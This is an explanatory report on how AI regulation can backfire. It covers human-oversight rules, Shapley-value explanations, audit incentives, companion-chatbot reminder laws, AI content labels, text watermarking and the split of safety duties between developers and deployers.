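*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful reading of the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten of those papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Without that feedback, people cannot learn when to trust the AI. When people had explanations but no feedback, the human–AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they had both, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval around that estimate includes zero. No experiment deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

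Real reviewers often cannot get such feedback. A lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A nurse who responds to a warning cannot know what would have happened otherwise. A biopsy may eventually show whether a radiologist was right, but the result can come weeks later and go to someone else.

### Rules that require a person in charge

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, and a companion provision requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. The main exception is remote biometric identification,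 such as picking out a face in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties start on the same dates as those in Article 13.

Awareness of automation bias is an odd requirement, because there is little evidence that warning people cures it. The two-person check also has less support than one might expect. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier studies in which people used AI to decide whether two photographs showed the same face. People did not surpass the AI's own accuracy in any of these studies. A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, but both will have seen the same AI suggestion, which may lead them to the same mistakes.

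Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, made the best-known case against human oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies cause harm by legitimising flawed systems. A government agency can answer objections to an unreliable algorithm by promising that an official will have the final say, and the official then takes the blame for errors instead of the agency or the supplier. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm.

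Whether requiring human review backfires depends on what would have happened without the requirement. Suppose that out of every 1,000 people, caseworkers alone would wrongly stop benefits for 50, a flawed algorithm alone for 90, and the algorithm with human review for 70. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, requiring review protects 20 people. If legislators accepted the algorithm only because review was promised, 20 more people wrongly lose benefits than if caseworkers had decided alone. The first half of Green's argument, that reviewers miss errors, has good experimental support. The second half is harder to test, because nobody can observe which systems agencies would have abandoned if they could not cite human review as a safeguard.

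Compulsory review can also reduce safety when the system is good. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials in which doctors worked through written cases. In the 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did very well. In the 2025 trial, doctors with GPT-4 made better care decisions but took longer, and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial, AI help improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors with AI were again not clearly better than the AI alone. Spitzer and colleagues also found that the model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who could read its reasoning.

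Taken at face value, these results suggest that a rule giving doctors the final say will sometimes make diagnosis worse. But written cases make the AI look better than it would on a ward, because someone has already examined the patient, decided what matters and recorded it without mistakes. Much of a doctor's skill on a ward goes into noticing what belongs in that description. The trials also count all errors equally, although a missed heart attack is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. They provide good evidence that doctors discard sound advice, but only weak evidence that a hospital could do without doctors.

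### Unusual cases, responsibility and appeal

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the classic reason for keeping a person involved. A formula might correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every week, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. A model can use only the inputs its developers gave it, and a person may know something else that matters. In a small example from the apartment experiments, people who had the model's help priced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms more accurately than the model did. They corrected part of the model's error, but they would have come even closer to the true price without its suggestion.

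Whether review prevents more errors than it causes depends partly on how common unusual cases are. Suppose that reviewers correct the system's errors in half of the unusual cases but wrongly override correct outputs in 1% of the ordinary ones. Review then reduces the total number of errors if unusual cases make up more than about 2% of the total. If reviewers wrongly override 5% of the ordinary cases, the threshold is about 9%. People tend to see exceptions where there are none, so the 5% assumption may be more realistic in many workplaces. However, preventing one catastrophe can justify many small mistakes.

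Another argument for human review is that it makes someone responsible for the decision. When an official signs a decision to cut someone's benefits, the recipient knows whom to question, and the official has a reason to be careful. A court can ask a caseworker why they acted, and can punish one who acted in bad faith. People may reasonably want this even if it doesn't reduce total harm. Green replies that this responsibility is often fictional. An official who has two minutes for each file, and needs a supervisor's permission to disagree with the computer, answers for a decision made by whoever bought the system. The argument therefore supports human review only when reviewers have time and authority.

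Appeals avoid several of these difficulties. A reviewer who checks every decision sees mostly correct ones and soon stops looking hard. Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and half of the people affected by those errors appeal, along with 5% of everyone else. The reviewer then receives about 73 cases, of which 25 are wrong. That is roughly one in three, compared with one in twenty when every decision is reviewed. People who appeal can also supply information the model lacked, such as proof that a debt belonged to someone else.

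People must know that something is wrong before they can appeal, and explanations seem to help with this. In the FCA's experiment, more than nine in ten participants spotted the false debt collection under every form of explanation. Only 31 to 51% objected when the algorithm had ignored a relevant income, and fewer than half of the people wrongly treated may go to the trouble of appealing. Appeals suit credit and benefits much better than hospital care, because an agency can reverse a decision and pay what it owes, while an appeal comes too late for a patient whom a warning system missed.

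## Explanations that satisfy a rule without informing people

Most of the rules described earlier allow a company with a black-box model to give people grounds for an appeal by adding a post-hoc explanation. This doesn't change the model, so patients and borrowers lose no accuracy. They benefit only if the explanation is true of the model and tells them what they need to know. It is often hard to be sure of either, even with the best-known method.

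### How Shapley attribution works

Shapley attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the calculation in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, a popular program introduced in 2017, treats the inputs as the members and the output as the winnings.

Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a score of 50 and one applicant 38. The calculation divides the 12-point gap among income, debts and the other inputs. It starts from the average score, which is the best guess with no information about the applicant, then adds the inputs one at a time and records how far each one moves the guess. An input's effect can depend on which inputs came before it, so the calculation covers every possible order and assigns each input its average effect. These average effects always add up to the full difference, here −12.

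With two inputs there are only two orders. If v is the best guess at the output given the inputs in brackets, the first input's credit is

½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

A model with 20 inputs has more than a million such sets of inputs, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample.

### Two inputs that always match

Suppose the lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the application form and once from a bank statement, and the two figures always match. The model uses only the figure from the form. Its output for one applicant is 1 above average.

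Measured from the average, v(none) is 0, while v(1) and v(1, 2) are both 1. The difficulty is v(2), the best guess for someone who knows only the bank statement figure. The model needs a value for the first input, and there are two standard ways to fill it in:

- The interventional version, which some papers call marginal, draws the missing value from all applicants. Their average output is 0 on this scale, so v(2) = 0.
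- The conditional version draws it only from applicants with the same bank statement figure. They all have the same income on the form too, so v(2) = 1.

The credits are then:

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| First input | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Second input | ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0 | ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.5 |

Both columns add up to 1, and neither contains a mistake. The two versions can disagree even when the inputs don't match perfectly. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a model with two yes-or-no inputs that again uses only the first. If "yes" and "no" are equally common and the inputs agree 90% of the time, the conditional version gives the second input 40% of the credit for an applicant with two yeses, while the interventional version gives it none.

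### Which version a rule should demand

The interventional version describes what the model does with its inputs. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that it can show a developer whether a medical model depends on weight or on body mass index. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) recommends it for loan applicants who want to know what directly raises their chances.

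But the interventional version gets its answer by running the model on people who don't exist, such as an applicant with a high income on the bank statement and an average one on the form. Some statisticians therefore prefer the conditional version for managing risk, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Another argument for the conditional version is that its credits would stay the same if the lender rebuilt the model to use only the bank statement. Every real applicant would still get exactly the same output, but the interventional credits would switch from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1.

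The conditional version can also help expose discrimination. Suppose the first input is an applicant's neighbourhood, the second is ethnicity, and the two always go together. A model that uses only neighbourhood still treats ethnic groups differently, as American lenders did through redlining, the practice of refusing loans in minority districts. The interventional version gives ethnicity a credit of 0, which is true of the formula but would wrongly reassure an inspector. The conditional version gives it 0.5. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses this advantage but finds serious problems with both versions.

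Evite and colleagues observe that what counts as a good explanation depends on the audience, and so does the choice between the interventional and conditional versions. A rule like the American one, which entitles refused applicants to the lender's actual reasons, should require the interventional version, because the conditional version could put those reasons in the wrong order. If the lender held ten matching records of income and the model used only one, the conditional version would divide income's influence equally among all ten, and a less important factor might top the list. A regulator looking for hidden discrimination should ask for the conditional version as well. A rule that only requires "an explanation" lets the company choose which version to give.

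### Unfaithful, unstable and hard to test

Neither version shows people what would happen if they changed something. In the earlier example, two drugs are safe together but harmful alone. A patient who takes only the first has a predicted risk of 1, compared with an average of 0.5. Both versions assign 0.25 to taking the first drug and 0.25 to not taking the second. Yet either stopping the first drug or adding the second would cut the predicted risk to 0.

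Other post-hoc methods explain the black box with a simpler model, such as a short formula, that usually gives the same answer. If the two agree on 90% of applicants, the formula gives a false account of one decision in ten, and a refused applicant cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. Rudin made this objection in 2019. Even when the two agree, the formula may reach the answer for different reasons.

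Explanations can also be unstable. Two applicants with almost identical records may receive different main reasons, because the black-box model's output changes sharply with a small difference or because the explanation software drew a different random sample. When two factors receive nearly equal credit for a decision, running the same software twice on the same applicant can reverse their order.

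No agreed test shows which explanation is right. A lender can check a prediction by waiting to see whether the borrower repays, but no later event will show whether the explanation should have given income a score of 1 or 0.5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites a list of four different quantities that researchers have called the Shapley value. Developers can also deliberately make explanations misleading, so regulators should not accept a company's explanation as proof that its model is sound.

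A statement about what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income, is easier to check because an inspector can rerun the model with that change. But a true statement can still mislead if it leaves too much out. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2026) warns that partial explanations can lead people to misread a model and act against their own interests. An applicant who hears only that low savings counted against them might stop paying off a credit card to save money, and end up with a worse score because the model also counts debt.

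A poor explanation increases harm if it leads people to act on a wrong reason, drop a justified appeal or trust the system too much. The explanation alone does not make a rule backfire, since the model makes the same mistakes as before.

### Audits that reward opacity

Companies decide how much to explain partly according to what is profitable, and regulation can change that. *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits* (Lambin and Raizonville, 2022) models one firm and one regulator. The firm's algorithm may cause harm that the firm did not intend. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how much effort to put into preventing misconduct. The regulator chooses how often to audit, and fines the firm if an audit proves misconduct. Every algorithm has a natural level of explainability, and moving away from it raises the firm's costs or makes the algorithm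 less accurate.

Explainability makes misconduct cheaper for the firm to find and prevent, but it may also help the auditor. The firm's expected fine is

chance of misconduct × chance of an audit × chance that the audit detects it × fine.

Suppose the first two chances are 20% and 50%, and the fine is £1 million. If a clearer algorithm raises the chance of detection from 30% to 80%, the expected fine rises from £30,000 to £80,000. The firm will keep its algorithm opaque unless clarity saves it at least £50,000 elsewhere.

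Lambin and Raizonville found that audits encourage explainability if they work equally well on every algorithm. If audits work much better on explainable algorithms, and explainability saves firms little, firms make their algorithms more opaque. Forcing firms to disclose how explainable their algorithms are can make this worse, because the regulator may then concentrate its audits where they are most likely to succeed. The published version, *From Black Box to Glass Box* (2025), repeats the warning that audits may make opaque algorithms more common.

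This result depends on the regulator having to prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville note that firms would have a much stronger incentive to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence. The result also concerns opacity rather than harm. In the model, a firm that faces no audits makes no effort to prevent misconduct, so audits cannot increase the expected damage from misconduct, however opaque they make the algorithm. The 2022 paper nevertheless suggests that it may be better not to regulate at all when audits lead to opacity.

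Lambin and Raizonville also suggest a minimum standard of explainability, which in their model could remedy the side effects of audits. Regulators would first have to define and measure explainability, which they acknowledge is a challenge. The disagreement over Shapley attribution suggests that this would be very difficult.

### Full explanations and price wars

A group from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Southern California found that full explanations can hurt customers even if they are free and accurate. Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, modelled two competing firms, their customers and a policymaker. The policymaker sets a level of explanation, ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Customers differ in how much they value quality and in what kind of explanation suits them. A customer's benefit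 from a product is

value of its quality − price − t(1 − ξ)d,

where d is the distance between the firm's way of explaining and the one that would suit the customer, and t is how much customers mind a poor fit.

Suppose two lenders offer equally good loans but explain their decisions differently. Each can charge slightly more to customers who prefer its explanations. This markup shrinks as the lenders explain more, and it disappears when they explain everything. Both lenders are then equally clear to everyone, so they can compete only on price. They may cut prices until they lose money and exit the market, leaving their customers without a loan.

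Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that requiring only partial explanations is sometimes best. When the two firms use the same method of explaining, the best mandatory level depends on the cost of quality multiplied by t. Full explanation is best if this product is no more than 4/9. If the product is 1, the best level is 4/9, less than half of a full explanation. But they found that a mandate at the right level generally leaves society at least as well off as a rule that lets firms opt out.

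The published version, *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (2025), judges policies by what customers gain and favours flexible rules over both full explanation and no regulation. The mechanism the university emphasises is also different. In *Tepper School Study Finds Limited Explanations in AI Might Benefit Consumers*, Davis says customers may prefer less than full explanation because it encourages firms to offer better products.

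The 2022 result assumes that customers choose between firms partly by how well the firms explain their decisions. That is plausible for some loans and insurance policies, but emergency patients do not choose a hospital by its warning score. The result also assumes that the price war drives firms out of the market. Otherwise, customers benefit from the lower prices. In some cases, the model has no stable outcome under full explanation, which is not evidence of harm. Customers in the model also like explanations for their own sake and never use them to find an error. The model is therefore a reason to doubt that more explanation always makes customers better off, but it provides little evidence about safety.

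### Simple models or targeted explanations

Regulators who worry about black-box lending can limit lenders to simple models, or allow complex ones and demand explanations. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these policies. In the paper's setup, a lender wants the most accurate predictions, while a regulator wants something slightly different, such as a smaller gap in approvals between ethnic groups. The regulator cannot take in the lender's whole model but can see a summary, which is the linear formula on a few inputs that best matches the model's output. The regulator can limit the lender to such formulas, or allow any model whose summary contains the numbers it has chosen.

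They proved that allowing complex models is better for the regulator whenever the difference between the regulator's and the lender's ideal models is easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model. Predicting repayment well may take hundreds of inputs, while the two sides may disagree about only three of them. With a summary of those three, the regulator can settle the dispute and leave the lender free to use the rest. If the disagreement is large and involves hundreds of inputs, requiring a simple model can be better for the regulator.

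The choice of inputs for the summary also matters. Most explanation software aims for a general summary, which uses the inputs that best describe how the model behaves on average. A targeted summary uses the inputs most closely related to the harm in question, such as those that best predict an applicant's ethnic group.

Blattner and colleagues tested the policies on about 300,000 credit files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. Their complex models were boosted trees with 518 inputs, while the simple models and the summaries used five. They assumed that the lender approves anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying:

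| Policy | Approval gap between majority and minority applicants (percentage points) | Mean squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, targeted summary | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The targeted summary almost eliminated the gap and raised the prediction error by 10%. Restricting the lender to a simple model of its own choice left a larger gap and raised the error by 18%.

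In a second test, the regulator wanted the model to predict defaults well in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. A complex model with a targeted summary was more accurate than the regulator's preferred simple model in both conditions. In good times, however, the complex model's error was 0.125, higher than the 0.104 of the simple model the lender would have chosen.

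These results assume that the regulator knows the data as well as the lender does, and that the lender wants only accuracy, so the lender has no reason to hide discrimination in parts of the model that the summary leaves out. The regulator must also know which harm to look for. For example, nobody could have targeted the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records before someone had noticed it.

The simple models were also weak, because a linear formula with five inputs is much cruder than a good additive model, which could have used many more of the 518. The test therefore measures the loss from a very strict simplicity rule, and the loss would probably be smaller under a rule that allowed explainable boosting machines. The targeted summary is also a tool for supervisors. It might have helped an Austrian regulator examine Dun & Bradstreet's scoring, but it would not have told CK why the phone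 company refused a €10 contract.

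## Mandatory labels and reminders

Some transparency rules require companies only to tell people that AI is involved, not to explain how the system works. These rules don't change the model, so any harm must come from how people react to the information. Lawmakers have applied them mainly to chatbots that people treat as companions and to text and pictures made with AI.

### Reminders from companion chatbots

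A companion chatbot is a program that holds human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with its user over many sessions. After several suicides that news reports linked to chatbots, New York and California passed laws requiring notices that the chatbot is not human. The table lists the duties in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) and California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Its information on New York's penalties comes from Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

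| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Initial notice | Every user, at the start of a conversation, but no more than once a day | Users the company knows are minors; anyone else only if a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human |
| Repeated reminders | Every user, at least every three hours of continuing use | Known minors, at least every three hours of continuing use |
| Content of the reminder | The user is not communicating with a human | The chatbot is not human, and the user should take a break |
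| Enforcement | Attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |

Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

An adult who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening gets a notice each evening in New York but may never get one in California. An earlier version of the California bill would have required a notice for every user at the start and another every three hours, according to a California Assembly analysis.

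### Whether reminders make lonely people worse off

In February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a journal article that these reminders may fail or even do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. People in relationships with chatbots already know that their companion isn't human but become attached anyway. Many confide in it because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip. Since confiding in a companion deepens attachment, a reminder might strengthen the dependence that lawmakers want to prevent.

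Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also fear that a reminder could distress someone who has no other support. In the worst case, a suicidal user might want to leave this reality to "join" the chatbot. One young person who died expressed this wish in their final message.

*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026) reports that people interviewed by the research institute Data & Society found comfort in talking to a chatbot even though they knew it was not human. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same in discussions among users. Psychologists have long known that sharing intimate details brings people closer. Some chatbot users also say they are sad that their companion is artificial.

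The rest is inference, because these studies describe what users know and feel, and none measured what happened after a reminder appeared. Campos-Castillo acknowledges this gap in *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), and calls research on how to word and time reminders a top priority. The fear about suicide is based on a few deaths, in which other troubles may have driven both the chatbot use and the wish to escape. No trial has since come to light that gave reminders to only some users of companion chatbots and compared their outcomes with those of the other users.

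If users already know that the chatbot isn't human, a reminder gives them no new reason either to pull away or to confide. It could still distress some of them by bringing to mind a painful fact they knew but weren't dwelling on. It might also prompt others to call a friend. Only a trial could show which reaction is more common.

Lawmakers wanted to do more than correct a mistaken belief. A California Legislature analysis presents the bill as a response to emotional manipulation by chatbots, particularly in how they respond to talk of self-harm. New York's governor listed the reminders under the heading "Interrupt extended use", according to a press release reposted by Flack Broadcasting. A pause might help a user who has been talking for three hours even if the reminder tells them nothing new, and California's reminder tells minors to take a break. This argument is reasonable, but it has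 no more direct evidence than the case against reminders.

Even researchers who agree that users aren't confused disagree about what to do. Oduro doubts that notices are the most effective protection, but still recommends frequent ones that describe the risks and the signs of dependence, including during emotionally heavy exchanges. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo consider those exchanges the most dangerous time for a reminder. New York's reminders run on a timer, regardless of what the user is talking about, so some will appear during such exchanges.

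### Labels and the images without them

When a platform labels some AI-made content, people may assume that everything without a label is genuine. Researchers call this the implied-authenticity effect. It is a concern because a platform will never catch every fake.

When a platform labels some fake images, people are right to trust the unlabelled ones somewhat more. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images are fake and the platform labels half of the fakes. Of the 900 unlabelled images, 100 are fake, so the chance that an unlabelled image is fake has fallen from 20% to 11%. The harm is that people also trust those 100 fakes more, and these may include the most dangerous ones, because people who set out to deceive have the most reason to avoid a label.

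Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested this on 877 German Instagram users in April 2025. Each participant saw 12 posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that someone had made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event shown had really happened, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely):

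| Type of image | Change in rating due to labels |
|---|---|
| AI image with a label | −0.09 |
| All images without a label | +0.019 |
| Real photographs | +0.024 |
| AI images without a label | +0.011 (could be chance) |

The two labels worked equally well. They affected unlabelled images about a fifth as much as labelled ones, most clearly by increasing trust in real photographs, which is a benefit. The experiment was too small to establish whether trust in unlabelled fakes also rose.

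Taking the estimate for unlabelled fakes at face value, a platform that labels a share s of its fakes lowers average belief in fakes if

0.09s > 0.011(1 − s),

which means labelling more than about 11% of them. If unlabelled fakes gained the full 0.019, the threshold would be about 17%. The sum assumes that the boost stays the same however many fakes the platform labels, and that the fakes it misses are no more harmful than those it catches. A label that catches only harmless pictures could still do more harm than good.

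Other experiments have had mixed results on whether labelling only some content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 participants in total, that found this effect. *It Works When It Works* found only limited evidence of it for political images.

### True stories with AI pictures, false stories with real ones

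A label shows how an image was made, but many readers take it as a judgement on whether the story is true. Both true and false stories can appear with either AI-generated or real images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) tested all four combinations on 1,354 people in Europe and the United States. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants recognised the claim as false 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one.

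Despite that small gain, people who saw labels became slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. They were less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with ordinary photographs. Their average score on a standard measure of this ability fell from 0.47 to 0.41, where 0 means they could not tell true from false at all. The drop only just reached statistical significance, and a different mix of posts could have changed the overall result. Still, it is the closest to a measured backfire among these rules. Three-quarters of the participants who saw the labels said they would like them on real social media.

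Other studies have also found a loss of belief in true stories, including the larger of the two on partial labelling. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 people in which AI labels on science posts made correct information seem less credible and misinformation more credible. These findings give some support to European broadcasters, whose *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (EBU, 2026) warns that a broad definition of "deepfake" would put labels on a great deal of trusted journalism. In a British experiment by Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), people who believed a news picture was AI-made rated the outlet lower and were less interested in its newsletter, even when the picture was a real photograph.

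Labeling political arguments as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how persuasive they are. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to an AI, a human expert or no one.

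### The EU's marking duty and watermarks in text

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text about matters of public interest (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*). It also requires generative AI providers to mark their systems' output, including text, so that software can detect it. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

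By the end of July, about 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to comply, the European Commission reports. Google was already watermarking most of its AI text, according to Information Age. Anthropic began watermarking the output of its Claude models worldwide because it had no durable way to limit the watermarks to Europe, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). By early December it had extended them to many older models.

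A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word from a list of candidates. When several fit equally well, such as "overcast" and "grey", a random number normally determines the choice. Watermarking makes the choice depend on a secret key and the few preceding words instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match it more often than they would by chance.

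In a simplified version, suppose that a passage contains 200 choices between two equally good words. A human writer would match the key about 100 times by luck, and a count of 130 or more would come up less than once in 10,000 passages. The method's strengths and weaknesses follow from this:

| Passage | Expected matches out of 200 | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|
| Written or translated by the model | 200 | Yes |
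| Written by the model, then edited so that only 60 of its choices survive | 130 | Yes |
| Written by a person, with 10 of the words chosen by the model in proofreading | 105 | No |
| Written by the model, then completely reworded | 100 | No |

A very short text is also hard to detect. If it contains only five such choices, a human writer will match all five by chance about one time in 32.

The journalist Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, objects that the burden will fall on people who use AI properly. A watermark shows only that AI was involved, and people hostile to any use of AI can cite it to accuse someone of cheating. The code does not require marks on text that a model has only corrected or translated, but Anthropic's watermark covers such text too. Someone determined to deceive can reword the text or use a model that adds no mark.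 Friedl, in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with "General Purpose AI Detectability"* (2026), similarly argues that the code pays too little attention to malicious users.

Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of the model's own words for the watermark to be detected, and that the watermark contains nothing that identifies the user. It also reports that readers who compared answers with and without the watermark saw no difference in quality. The arithmetic above supports the company's claim about proofreading. But if someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will carry as strong a mark as an essay Claude made up, even though the ideas and argument are the writer's own.

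Such a writer is harmed only if someone runs the detector and misreads the result. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that a mark does not prove authorship and says only approved organisations can use the text detector. That keeps casual accusers from using it, but educational organisations are eligible, and an accusation of cheating can do serious damage there. Some people already use commercial detectors that judge text by its style. Compared with those, a watermark check is much less likely to flag someone who wrote every word unaided, provided the passage is long enough.

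The objection is right about who can escape the marks. But the marks may still catch some spammers and propagandists, since many may not bother to reword what they publish. There is no known count of either false accusations or exposed deceptions.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

Visible labels are the only measure here that experiments have shown to do harm, chiefly by making people doubt true stories. The effects are small, and the labels also reduce belief in fakes. It is still uncertain whether they make unlabelled fakes more believable. They appear to do very little to protect people against AI-written persuasion.

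Chatbot reminders and text watermarks are only suspected of causing harm. The possible harm from reminders is serious enough to justify testing them in a trial before more states copy New York's requirement for timed reminders. The risk from watermarks is more ordinary, and schools and employers could largely avoid it by not treating a watermark as proof of cheating.

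## How companies shift or avoid safety duties

Companies have little reason to resist labels and reminders, which are cheap. Testing, safeguards and audits cost much more, so a company that has to pay for them may try to leave the work to someone else or arrange its business so that the rule doesn't apply.

### Two companies and one product

Most AI products pass through at least two companies. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, the researcher Benjamin Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. A developer trains a general-purpose model, tests it for common faults and adds safeguards. A deployer adapts the model for hospitals, checks it on clinical work and monitors its errors. If the law makes only the deployer responsible for the result, the developer may do less safety work.

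*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to work out when weak safety regulation makes an AI product less safe. The 2025 preprint contains the mathematics, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in July 2026.

In the simplest version, the developer moves first and brings the model's safety from zero up to b₀. The deployer then raises it to b₁, the safety of the finished product. Customers pay r for each unit of final safety. The developer receives a share d of this revenue, and the deployer receives the rest. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds, because the easy improvements come first. The payoffs are:

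developer: d·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²

deployer: (1 − d)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each company. Either company can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

To find what happens without a rule, start with the deployer, which takes b₀ as given. An extra unit of safety earns it (1 − d)r and costs 2c₁(b₁ − b₀). It stops when the two are equal:

b₁ = b₀ + (1 − d)r ÷ 2c₁

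The deployer adds the same amount whatever it receives, so any safety the developer adds carries through to the finished product. An extra unit earns the developer dr and costs 2c₀b₀, so it chooses

b₀ = dr ÷ 2c₀.

Suppose the companies split revenue equally (d = 0.5), r = 2, and c₀ = c₁ = 1. The developer then raises safety to 0.5, and the deployer adds another 0.5, for a final safety level of 1. Each company receives 1 in revenue and spends 0.25, for a profit of 0.75.

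### A weak rule for the deployer

Now suppose a regulator forbids the deployer to sell anything with a safety below 0.8. The product already exceeds this minimum, with a safety of 1, but the developer now knows that the deployer must reach 0.8 even if the developer does nothing.

If the developer invests nothing, the deployer would prefer to stop at a safety level of 0.5, but the law requires 0.8. Reaching 0.8 costs the deployer 0.8² = 0.64 and brings in 0.8, so it earns 0.16, which is still better than walking away. The developer earns 0.8 without spending anything, more than the 0.75 it earned before, so it stops investing and final safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

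The table compares this with other rules, keeping the revenue share fixed:

| Minimum safety required | Developer's b₀ | Final safety b₁ | Developer earns | Deployer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 from deployer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 from deployer | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 from deployer | 0.105 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 from developer | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
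| 0.6 from developer, 1.2 from deployer | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A minimum for the deployer backfires here only if it lies between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the developer would lose more revenue by doing nothing than it would save. The worst choice is just above 0.75, where the product loses almost a quarter of its safety. A regulator could easily choose a minimum in this range by setting it slightly below the safety of current products, expecting it to affect only careless companies.

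A strict rule for the deployer alone makes the product safer, but the developer takes all the profit. To reach 1.2 unaided, the deployer would have to spend 1.44 and would receive only 1.2, so it would leave the market and the developer would earn nothing. The developer therefore contributes just enough, about 0.105, to keep the deployer in business. A deployer with any expense that the model leaves out, such as rent, would still leave.

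### Rules for both companies

In the last row of the table, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they did without a rule. This raises the question of why the companies needed a rule to reach that outcome.

Neither company can rely on the other to keep an agreement. Suppose they agree that the developer will invest 0.6 and the deployer will bring the product to 1.2. Once the developer has invested, the deployer earns slightly more by stopping at 1.1 (0.85 instead of 0.84). That leaves the developer with 0.74, less than it would have earned without the agreement. The developer expects this, so it invests only 0.5. A law that binds both companies removes the problem, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

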